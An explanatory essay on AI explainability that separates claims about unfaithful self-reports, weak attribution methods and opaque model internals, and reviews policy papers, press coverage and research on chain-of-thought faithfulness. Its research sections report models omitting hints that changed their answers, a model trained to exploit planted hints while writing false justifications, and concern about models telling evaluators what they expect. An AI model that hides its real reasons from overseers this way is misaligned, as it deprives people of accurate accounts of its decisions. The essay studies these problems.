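# Unfaithful self-reports, weak attribution methods and the claim that AI internals cannot be understood: three claims often treated as one

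## What are the three claims, and what is each one about?

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks that predict how a piece of text continues. When an institution uses a language model for a decision about a person, that person and the auditor will both want to know the reason. Policy papers and commentary on explaining such decisions often make one of three pessimistic claims. The self-report claim is that models' explanations of themselves are unreliable. The attribution claim is that post-hoc attribution methods, the usual way to score which inputs mattered to an output, are weak. The internals claim is that nobody can understand the computation inside these models. Each claim is about something different, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the other two without contradiction, though writers treat them as interchangeable.

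### How a language model produces text

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the result as a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, the numbers after layer 20 are the input's numbers plus everything the attention and perceptron parts of layers 1 to 20 have added. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software around the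 model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Two sets of numbers are at work here. The weights determine how each part transforms what it receives; training sets them, and after training they stay fixed. The activations are the numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input, so they differ from one input to the next. Weights and activations together make up the model's internals. Anyone who holds the model's files can read both exactly, repeat any run and change any number midway, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out. What researchers lack is an account of what the numbers are doing. (Outsiders often lack the files too, since many companies offer their models only as a service, but that is a problem of access.)

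Many models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer as well as explain it. It may still leave out things that shaped the answer, because much of the computation happens in the activations between one token and the next.

### One refusal, three procedures

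In an invented example, a bank feeds loan applications to a language model, which outputs "approve" or "refuse". One application lists an income of £31,000, two missed credit-card payments, eight months in the current job and an address in a poor district. The model outputs "refuse", and a loan officer wants to know why.

If she asks the model, it writes that the two missed payments made the loan too risky. That sentence is a self-report, a term for anything a model writes about its own reasoning, reasons or internal state, before or after its answer. The model produces it as it produces any other text, with the refusal now part of the input. Nothing in that process forces the sentence to draw on the activations that led to the refusal. The training text surely contained many remarks about missed payments and risk, and a model could produce a sensible reason from those alone. If the bank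 had asked for reasoning first, the chain of thought could have influenced the decision, though it might still have left out the district.

The bank's analyst can instead score the words of the application. Post-hoc attribution methods, which analysts apply after training, estimate how much each input contributed to an output. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of the application and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. SHAP splits the prediction into a contribution from each input. A saliency map uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input value changed slightly. An algorithm chosen by the analyst produces the explanation, and the language model supplies only outputs or gradients. Suppose the analyst gets 0.45 for the district, 0.20 for the missed payments and little for anything else. These scores rank the inputs but don't show what the model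 did with the district to reach "refuse".

The remaining option is to examine the model's internals. A researcher with the model's files records the activations while the model processes the application. She has already used thousands of other applications to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a given property from activations, in this case "poor district". If the probe works, the activations contain that information, but the refusal may not depend on it. To test that, she runs the model on a copy of the application with a wealthier address and transfers an activation from that run into the original one, which is called activation patching. If "refuse" becomes "approve", the activation carried something that the decision depended on. Her explanation is a hypothesis she wrote about parts of the network, and the experiment could have contradicted it.

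Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal components and steps cause a model's behaviour, with interventions as the test. Its tools include probing, patching and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. A verbaliser is a language model prompted or trained to describe activations in words, whether its own or another model's. Its output can look just like a self-report, which is one reason to keep track of what produced a sentence as well as what the sentence is about.

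Each procedure can fail while the other two hold up. Suppose the analyst deletes the missed payments and the refusal stands, then changes the district and the decision flips. The model's stated reason was wrong, but the scores and the patching experiment both correctly pointed to the district. In a second case, the model correctly names the district, but a saliency map gives its highest score to the applicant's middle initial. In a third, the self-report and the scores both identify the district and survive checking, but patching any single activation changes nothing, perhaps because the model carries the information along several routes at once. The researcher has not found a compact mechanism, but she has no grounds yet for concluding that none exists.

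### Faithful, plausible and monitorable explanations

The missed-payments sentence is difficult for the officer because it sounds right. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account of this problem. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because legal consequences follow from it.

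Jacovi and Goldberg also conclude that asking people to rate explanations does not test faithfulness. If the raters understood the model, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Better performance by users doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it because the more plausible highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

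What would test it, then? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests in use, and they do not vouch for all of them:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently has therefore failed.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations that change sharply between near-identical applications with the same outcome are then suspect.
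- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Erasing the words with the highest scores should then change the decision.

The independence in the last assumption is doubtful even for a loan, where a missed payment may matter only at a low income.

Newer tests also rely on behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for example, uses a predictor that is given a model's answer and chain of thought for one question and predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered one. The more the chain of thought improves the prediction, the more faithful it is considered. All such tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats as an open problem. At a minimum,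 it must be possible for an explanation to fail the test, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies to descriptions of activations.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that one counter-example proves very little about whether an explanation method is faithful, which matters for both the self-report and attribution claims. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it departs from the model's real process. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or range of inputs, and to ask whether it is faithful enough for the purpose.

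Monitorability, a different property, is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell that a model is doing something unwanted, even if the text is not a full account. A chain of thought containing the words "poor district, so refuse" would alert the bank's compliance team even if it omitted half of what went into the decision. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, add that monitorability depends on the reader, since one monitor may catch what another misses.

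Their experiments show that one property can be present without the other. In one, the language model DeepSeek-14B analysed code for security flaws, and the researchers removed from its activations a direction associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 when they removed random directions. The difference is statistically borderline, but it is some evidence that the written step had a counterpart in the computation. A jury of three other language models then graded the analyses, using the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human grade 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time.

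The other experiment used factual questions with a hint that appealed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor distinguished answers that the hint had changed from answers that it hadn't, but a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Seven separate analyses of the internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. Li and colleagues say that such a mechanism may still exist, and that the failure to find one does not make the reasoning text unfaithful.

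### What would count against each claim

| Claim | What researchers examine | What produces the explanation | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report claim: models' explanations of themselves are unreliable | Text that the model writes about itself | The model | Stated reasons that regularly match the factors that change the output, including where a more respectable reason was available |
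| Attribution claim: post-hoc attribution methods are weak | Scores computed from inputs and outputs, or from gradients | An algorithm that an analyst runs on the model | Scores that regularly predict what happens when someone removes or changes the inputs, and that depend on the model's weights |
| Internals claim: nobody can understand the internals | Weights and activations | Researchers, with tools such as probes, patching and sparse autoencoders | A correct account of how a model produces some behaviour, confirmed by interventions |

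The self-report and attribution claims are about how often existing explanations go wrong, so the evidence for them consists of rates, which may differ by model, task and method. The internals claim is about what is possible, and a single well-tested account of a mechanism is enough to refute its strict form. Such an account would not refute the weaker claim that nobody can understand a large model completely. The claim that nobody yet understands a given model well is weaker still, and few people dispute it. Barez and colleagues write that methods for understanding models have lagged behind what the models can do, and they list serious limits of current techniques, which they regard as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers.

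### "Explainability" and "interpretability"

The usual terms do little to distinguish the claims. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human. Explainability answers a "why" question, such as why the model recommended accepting a credit application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and it answers "how". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that NIST, the US standards agency, takes the opposite view. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". So if a bank announces that its loan model is "not interpretable",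 a reader who follows the Institute will take this as a statement about the model's internals, while a reader who follows NIST will take it as one about what a loan refusal means to the people who deal with it.

Researchers also disagree about whether the two words mean the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues do too in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), but they note that others separate them. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners and academics treated the words as interchangeable, though 10 of the 15 connected interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its inner workings.

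"Mechanistic interpretability" is a narrower term. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, not the surrounding software that picks tokens, adds prompts or calls tools. They class reading a chain of thought as a system-level explanation, so it falls outside the definition. An ontic explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than convenient fictions that might be good enough for rough prediction. A causal-mechanistic explanation traces the steps from input to output without gaps, so neither a correlation between refusals and poor districts nor the analyst's score of 0.45 would qualify. A falsifiable explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong.

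Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition is one proposal, and it is stricter than some. Barez and colleagues ask only that a study engage with the internals and support causal claims by intervening on them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also usefully distinguish two senses of "faithful". An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own. Suppose the bank finds that the rule "refuse anyone from a poor district who earns under £35,000" reproduces every decision its model has made. The rule would be behaviourally faithful on those applications, but the model might still reach each refusal through different steps.

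## How do policy papers and commentary run the claims together?

Writers who run the three claims together usually put two or three of them under one term, most often "explainability" or "black box", and leave readers to make the connection. Few explicitly argue from one claim to another. Sometimes they cite evidence for one claim to support a different one. Many documents make only one of the claims, and some distinguish all three. A document that only lists two of the problems together is imprecise rather than wrong, because it doesn't infer one from the other.

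### A paper for bank supervisors

*Managing explanations*, by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, is a careful paper, but it runs the claims together in nearly all of these ways. It is written for supervisors who have to decide whether a bank may use a complex model to approve loans or calculate its capital.

Part of the confusion arises because official bodies use "explainability" to mean different things. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect their definitions. US agencies define it as how an AI system uses inputs to produce outputs, which is roughly what attribution scores are supposed to show. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, defines it as how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD wants people affected by an outcome to understand how it came about, and a fluent self-report could seem to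 meet that standard.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues rightly treat explainability as a matter of degree. They write that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to conclude "yes, to a certain extent", and that what counts as enough depends on the context and on who is asking. Later on the same page, however, they write that some models are "inherently not interpretable" because their complexity, non-linearity and number of parameters make it impossible to connect their outputs to understandable rules, patterns or inputs. This is the strict form of the internals claim, and it includes a strong version of the attribution claim, because SHAP and LIME are meant to connect outputs to inputs. The paper then recommends SHAP and LIME for these same models.

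Two pages later, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues come close to inferring one claim from another. They write that deep neural networks have several hidden layers and thousands of parameters that interact non-linearly, and that nobody can conclusively attribute the output to combinations of inputs. They don't write "therefore", but the layers and parameters are the only reason they give, so in effect they argue from a premise about internals to a conclusion about attribution. The inference is weak. An analyst can change the income on a loan application and rerun the model, however large it is. Dividing the credit among inputs is hard because the inputs interact, which can happen even in a rule three lines long.

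The paper's evidence on techniques is a list of five limitations. Explanations may misrepresent the model's decision, change drastically after small changes to the data, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted standard for checking them, and misleading ones can look plausible. The heading covers "explainability techniques" in general, but the works cited, which date from 2018 to 2022, concern post-hoc methods. One note reports that methods which perturb the input are less stable than gradient-based methods, a comparison the list omits. In a footnote elsewhere, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention mechanistic and probing-based techniques as two of the four main categories for generative AI, but they do not discuss the limits of either.

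A separate box describes two ways to find out what goes on inside a language model. The first is the attribution graph, a partial map of the steps between a prompt and an output, which researchers at Anthropic drew for their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Despite its name, an attribution graph has little in common with SHAP scores, because it traces steps within the network. The second is chain of thought, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues introduce as "another approach to understanding what is going on in an LLM". They correctly warn that this text may imitate human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

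The warning applies only to chain of thought. Attribution graphs have their own weaknesses, but the box covers these only with the words "glimpse" and "partially", and the earlier list doesn't cover them. Because the box presents both as approaches to the same goal, a hurried reader could easily think the warning applies to both. Midway through the box, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also state the internals claim without qualification. They write that when people put worked examples of reasoning into a prompt, the examples are interpretable but the way the model uses them is not. Yet they have just described a method that partly traces how a model turns a prompt into a response.

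The box ends with a fourth matter, secrecy. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say firms will keep struggling to explain their applications because they may never learn how providers trained the underlying models or on what data. In the conclusion, they call this ignorance a "lack of explainability". But if a provider published its training data, the loan officer would still not know why the model refused her applicant, and a researcher who has the weights can run a patching experiment without seeing that data. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" to "black box" in Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, because people can see a model's numbers without knowing what they mean. Secrecy is a proper concern for regulators, who can reduce it by requiring disclosure. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice, which includes a documentation form for model providers,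 eases the problem somewhat.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a language model's output may vary on the same input, because a random draw decides which of the likely tokens comes next. That is true, but the draw happens after the network's own calculation and doesn't make that calculation any harder to understand. They also cite the idea that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, which would make it virtually impossible for anyone to fully understand a sophisticated system's decisions. This limit of human attention would apply equally to a very long decision tree.

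Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that the available explainability techniques have limitations when firms apply them to complex models such as language models. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but the conclusion covers every available technique, while the evidence for it consists of five limitations of post-hoc methods and a warning about chain of thought. That evidence supports the claims that attribution methods are weak and that self-reports can be unfaithful, but readers may well take the conclusion to mean that AI internals cannot be understood.

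Little of the paper's practical advice depends on AI internals being beyond understanding. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors ask for several explanation methods instead of one, set stricter standards for riskier uses, and permit some hard-to-explain models if they clearly perform better and the bank adds safeguards such as frequent stability tests. These suggestions all fit the view of explainability as a matter of degree. The argument is clearer in the guidance for insurers that they summarise, from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, because it bases caution on the weakness of the tools and makes no claim about what people can understand in principle. An insurer may have to accompany a complex system with a tool such as LIME, while recognising the tool's limits. If the risk is high or the tool isn't good enough, the insurer could use a simpler model.

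### Opacity in whole systems

Reports on AI safety often deal with systems made up of several models, which can be opaque in ways the three claims don't cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out research priorities from a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its executive summary makes none of the three claims. Its closest statement is a concern that when developers use AI to oversee AI, human operators may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. Operators could have that problem even if researchers fully understood each model.

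Casper and Mindermann call for ways to verify oversight that developers have handed to AI, and for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Their companion report on agents (AI systems that act with some independence) also lists auditability and legibility as separate principles. The summary avoids running the claims together largely because it lists research tasks and makes no claim about what researchers can or cannot understand.

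Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, made a gloomier argument in an editorial in *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight. They don't think this requires understanding every parameter, and they consider even partial understanding useful. They are especially concerned about two kinds of opacity. One arises when AI systems repeatedly design and refine other AI systems, so that people see the results but find the mechanisms increasingly hard to explain. The other arises when AI agents communicate with each other in ways that drift from human language. Both concerns are about where development is heading, and either could prove correct even if the internals of today's models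 turned out to be fairly easy to understand.

The proposed remedy relies partly on self-reports. According to TechRadar, Horvitz and West suggest that systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine. They also worry that models may learn to tell evaluators what the evaluators expect to hear, whatever the underlying reasoning. The same doubt applies to the explanations, although people could check some kinds of supporting information independently.

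The coverage is also blunter than the editorial. TechRadar quotes Horvitz and West's sentence that cycles of AI-led design "can outpace human understanding". But in the bullet points at the top of the article, TechRadar writes that human understanding of AI "is shrinking", a claim about the present that the quoted sentence does not make.

### Press reports and commentary

Some coverage makes only one of the claims but confuses separate points within it. In 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that AI models may be hiding their actual thought processes, and presented this as the finding of 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere. But the researchers' subject, as the article later shows, was monitorability. They had urged developers to study chain of thought as an imperfect but valuable way to watch what models do, and had warned that this visibility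 might not last. The claim about hiding matches a post on the social network X that the article reproduces, and NDTV supports it with another paper, in which Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 mentioned a hint they had used only 25% and 39% of the time, respectively. The article therefore presented a recommendation to use chain of thought while it is readable as a reason to distrust it.

*Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, distinguishes more clearly between whether chain of thought makes a model more capable and whether the text reflects the work the model is doing.

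The claim about internals also appears on its own, as in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, which doesn't mention self-reports or attribution scores. The article opens with the fear that neural networks are "largely inscrutable", then restates this as the problem that understanding part of a network does not always let engineers predict what the model will do. The second statement is much weaker. It could be true even if researchers understood every part separately, since the parts may combine in unexpected ways. The article covers an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, who blames the apparent opacity mostly on bad tools and a lack of imagination. It also reports doubts from Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind.

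*The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional about the same work by Cammarata, opens by stating flatly that nobody understands how language models work. It soon treats understanding as a matter of degree. People knew that steam engines worked long before scientific inquiry produced thermodynamics and explained the mechanics behind them. The essay says that mechanistic interpretability is very far from solved and that perhaps nobody will ever explain a network perfectly. A reader can accept both points and still expect useful partial explanations.

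Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* puts the claims side by side. Most of the essay concerns chain of thought. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, tells the magazine that this text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model, and that much of it can be removed. Those are separate points, because a step could accurately describe the model's reasoning and still contribute nothing to the answer. The studies the essay cites mostly remove or replace the text and check whether the model still answers correctly. These are behavioural tests, which don't require examining activations.

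Quanta Magazine also notes that the workings of the newest commercial models are trade secrets, which is a fair reason to doubt that results from smaller open models apply to them. Mitchell's essay calls AI systems black boxes, with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting protein structures, as the example. She adds that such systems are black boxes "even without a 'reasoning trace'", so she separates two of the claims and infers nothing about internals from unfaithful text. The essay's weakness is that Mitchell ends by waiting for a clearer account of what happens inside these systems, without mentioning the researchers who try to produce one by examining and altering a model's internals. A reader unfamiliar with that work could conclude that chain of thought had been the only way to study how a model works.

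### When evidence for one claim bears on another

Evidence from one area can sometimes be properly used in another. Fortune (2025) reported on research at Anthropic in which Claude answered an easy question almost immediately and then described a calculation it had supposedly carried out. Josh Batson, one of the researchers, said that the team's interpretability techniques "reveal no evidence at all of this having occurred". The team used the internals to check the self-report, and Fortune distinguishes between the two. The tools might have missed a calculation that did take place, but such a check is possible only if researchers can understand something about a model's internals.

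The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin repeats a more general argument of this kind from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which predates the survey on model internals. A transformer processes information in many components at once, but a chain of thought describes one step at a time, so the text is likely to leave out some of the routes by which the model reached its answer. It is legitimate to use evidence about internals to support the self-report claim, but this argument establishes less than it may seem to. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still emerging and comes mostly from smaller models, and that an incomplete chain of thought can give enough insight for a particular task.

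Reasoning in the other direction, from self-reports to internals, is harder to defend. The clearest case is in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, where Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that setting out an AI's "complete chain of thought", by which they mean its internal processing, is likely intractable. One of their reasons is that people give poor accounts of their own thinking.

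### Chain of thought mistaken for interpretability

The same confusion can make people too optimistic. The Social Science Research Council post *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) says that reasoning models could open up important parts of their own black box. OpenAI's o3 works through problems in a chain of thought but tends to show users only a sanitised summary. The post treats OpenAI's decision to withhold the full text as a decision about whether AI systems should be interpretable to users and outside auditors.

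There is a good case for disclosing the full chain of thought, since auditors could search it for signs of misconduct. But it is still the model's writing, and publishing it doesn't settle whether it faithfully shows how the model reached its answers. The word "internal" adds to the confusion. According to a note in the paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, OpenAI describes its models as producing an "internal chain of thought". Here "internal" means only that the model writes the text before it responds to the user.

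Barez and colleagues tried to count how often researchers make this mistake. They collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv that were at least eight pages long and had "CoT", "chain-of-thought" or "chain-based reasoning" in the abstract. The papers dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. A program split each paper into passages and picked the four most relevant to a fixed question. The language model GPT-4o then sorted the paper into one of three groups.

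According to GPT-4o's classification, 24.4% of the papers presented chain of thought as interpretable and used it to build a supposedly interpretable system or dataset. Another 3.4% only described it as interpretable, and 72.2% did neither. The combined monthly share of the first two groups ranged from 17% to 37% with no clear decline, even though evidence against the assumption that chain of thought is interpretable had been accumulating since 2023.

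The results by field are as follows:

| Field | Papers in the sample | Papers treating chain of thought as interpretability | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous vehicles | 27 | 17 | 63% |
| Medical AI | 42 | 16 | 38% |
| AI for law | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| All papers | 1,000 | 244 | 24% |

Barez and colleagues conclude that the assumption is more common where mistakes are most dangerous. The difference is large for autonomous vehicles, where they found 17 papers and the overall rate would predict about 7. For medicine, they found 16 and the rate would predict about 10, a difference that is suggestive but small in absolute terms. Four papers on law are too few to support any conclusion.

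The vehicle papers include systems that write a rationale for a car's planned path. Barez and colleagues imagine a car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the text would then look for the wrong fault. Some of the medical systems write step-by-step reasons for a diagnosis based on a scan, and these reasons can follow clinical guidelines closely whether or not the model used those guidelines to reach the diagnosis.

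GPT-4o's sorting is only roughly reliable. Barez and colleagues classified the latest 100 papers by hand, and their labels matched GPT-4o's on 83% of them. They reported a 5% rate of false positives, where GPT-4o marked a paper as making the claim and they did not. If that means 5 of the 100 papers, then in the other 12 disagreements GPT-4o either missed the claim or put the paper in the wrong one of the two groups that make it. The true share of papers making the claim could therefore be higher than the published one. The prompt was also slanted. It opened with the statement that chain of thought is not interpretable, followed by the question of whether the paper "still" claimed otherwise.

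A larger uncertainty is what each paper means by "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparent", which the prompt treats as synonyms. A paper on driving that calls its system interpretable because a passenger can read the reasons counts the same as a paper that claims to show how the network works. Only the second mistakes a self-report for an account of the internals, and the published figures do not separate the two.

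## What does the evidence show about models' accounts of themselves?

Researchers test three kinds of self-report, and each needs its own method. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, so researchers change the prompt or the chain itself and see whether the answer changes. An explanation given afterwards, like the bank model's sentence about missed payments, plays no part in the decision, but it should still let a reader predict what the model would do with a slightly different application. Researchers can check that prediction by giving the model such an application. A report of an internal state, such as "I'm uncertain", does not explain a particular answer, so researchers change something that should not affect the state and see whether the report changes anyway.

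### The hint experiment

The best-known figures come from a simple test of chain of thought. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that favours one option. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option, because the hint caused the switch in those cases, apart from chance variation. They then count how often the chain of thought mentions the hint. Since the researchers added the hint themselves, they know at least one real reason for the answer without looking inside the model.

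Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a much-cited early version of this test in 2023. In one set-up, the prompt opened with solved questions whose correct answer was always (A), and models then leaned towards (A) on a new question, even where it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it. *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Turpin, 2023) reports that biases of this sort cut accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. Turpin calls passing the test necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A chain of thought could mention the pattern and still misdescribe the rest of the model's reasoning.

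In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake metadata that contained the answer. In one of the more troubling hints, the prompt stated that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it. On average across all types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For the type that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were on average much longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

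The researchers then planted hints that pointed to wrong answers and rewarded the model in training for choosing those answers. The model learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and it often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead. The researchers also tried to make Claude's answers more faithful by training it on hard maths and coding problems, where it would need its chain of thought. The rate of faithful answers rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

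The researchers caution that the scenarios were contrived, the questions were multiple-choice, the models came from only two companies, and the range of hints was small. The most important caveat is that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. A harder task might force a model to write down more of its real reasoning.

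### How much the rate depends on the test

In *Lie to Me* (2026), a replication, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged its hints 74.8% of the time, nearly double the rate Anthropic reported. Three differences probably account for the gap: the hints were more explicit, the version of R1 available online may have changed, and the language model used to judge the texts accepted more wordings as acknowledgement. R1 therefore has no single rate, but even at the higher figure, about one in four influenced answers did not acknowledge the hint.

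Counting an explanation as faithful only if it mentions the hint may also be too strict. In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never names it, according to the Brazilian news article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed this test passed other tests of faithfulness. Turpin distinguishes between two influences on an answer, the written argument and whatever led the model to write it, which readers can't see. A model nudged towards option C may find a real argument for C and rely on it, in which case its text describes part of how it reached the answer but omits the nudge.

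*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than older designs do.

Results from tests with hints may not carry over to other situations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that a hint test involves one known input and one predefined change in behaviour. They cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points with hints but by only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

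### Ordinary questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that type of question.

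One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it ignored the hemispheres, wrote that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no again. Each chain of thought looks reasonable unless it is compared with the other. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

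The rates ranged from 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. The same Claude model left out the hint 75% of the time in Anthropic's experiment. The two results are compatible, and neither is the model's overall unfaithfulness rate, because they are fractions of different things. Anthropic's researchers looked only at answers that a hint had changed, so the 75% measures how often the text omits an influence once there is one. Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all their pairs, including the many in which no bias had much effect, so their 0.04% measures how often a strong, self-contradicting bias turns up at all on questions of this kind.

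Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may lead the model to recall different facts, and that its text may faithfully reflect them. This could explain some of the unfaithful pairs, since for the typical model, the facts were inconsistent but the argument didn't change in about half of them. But in a median of 18% of unfaithful pairs, the model used the same facts both times and argued differently, which differences in recall can't explain. Ambiguous questions had also inflated earlier versions of the results, and the range fell from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5% after five rounds of cleaning.

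They found another kind of failure in models' answers to problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition. One problem asked which exponents allow an equation to have solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, tried a single example with exponent 2, saw it fail, and said that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every exponent above 1. The final answer was right, but the text contained no such examination. In a fresh conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than non-reasoning models from the same three companies.

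By this behavioural standard, most of the responses were faithful. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that chain of thought is better for spotting bad reasoning, and so discounting an answer, than for certifying that an answer is sound. That seems right, because an auditor who finds a false step has learned something definite, but a text with no false steps may still leave out the step that mattered.

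### Explanations given afterwards

The obvious way to test a model's explanation of its behaviour is to change the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that finds surprising behaviour in models, edits the prompt, and measures the effect. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code that picks a random number and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but the arithmetic did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", Gemma made the error once in 30 attempts. If Gemma had attributed its mistake to the names, that explanation would have passed the test.

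Models' explanations often do badly on such tests. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) reports that Madsen and colleagues found low faithfulness across models in 2024. But anyone who claims that models' self-reports are unfaithful also has to account for a positive result.

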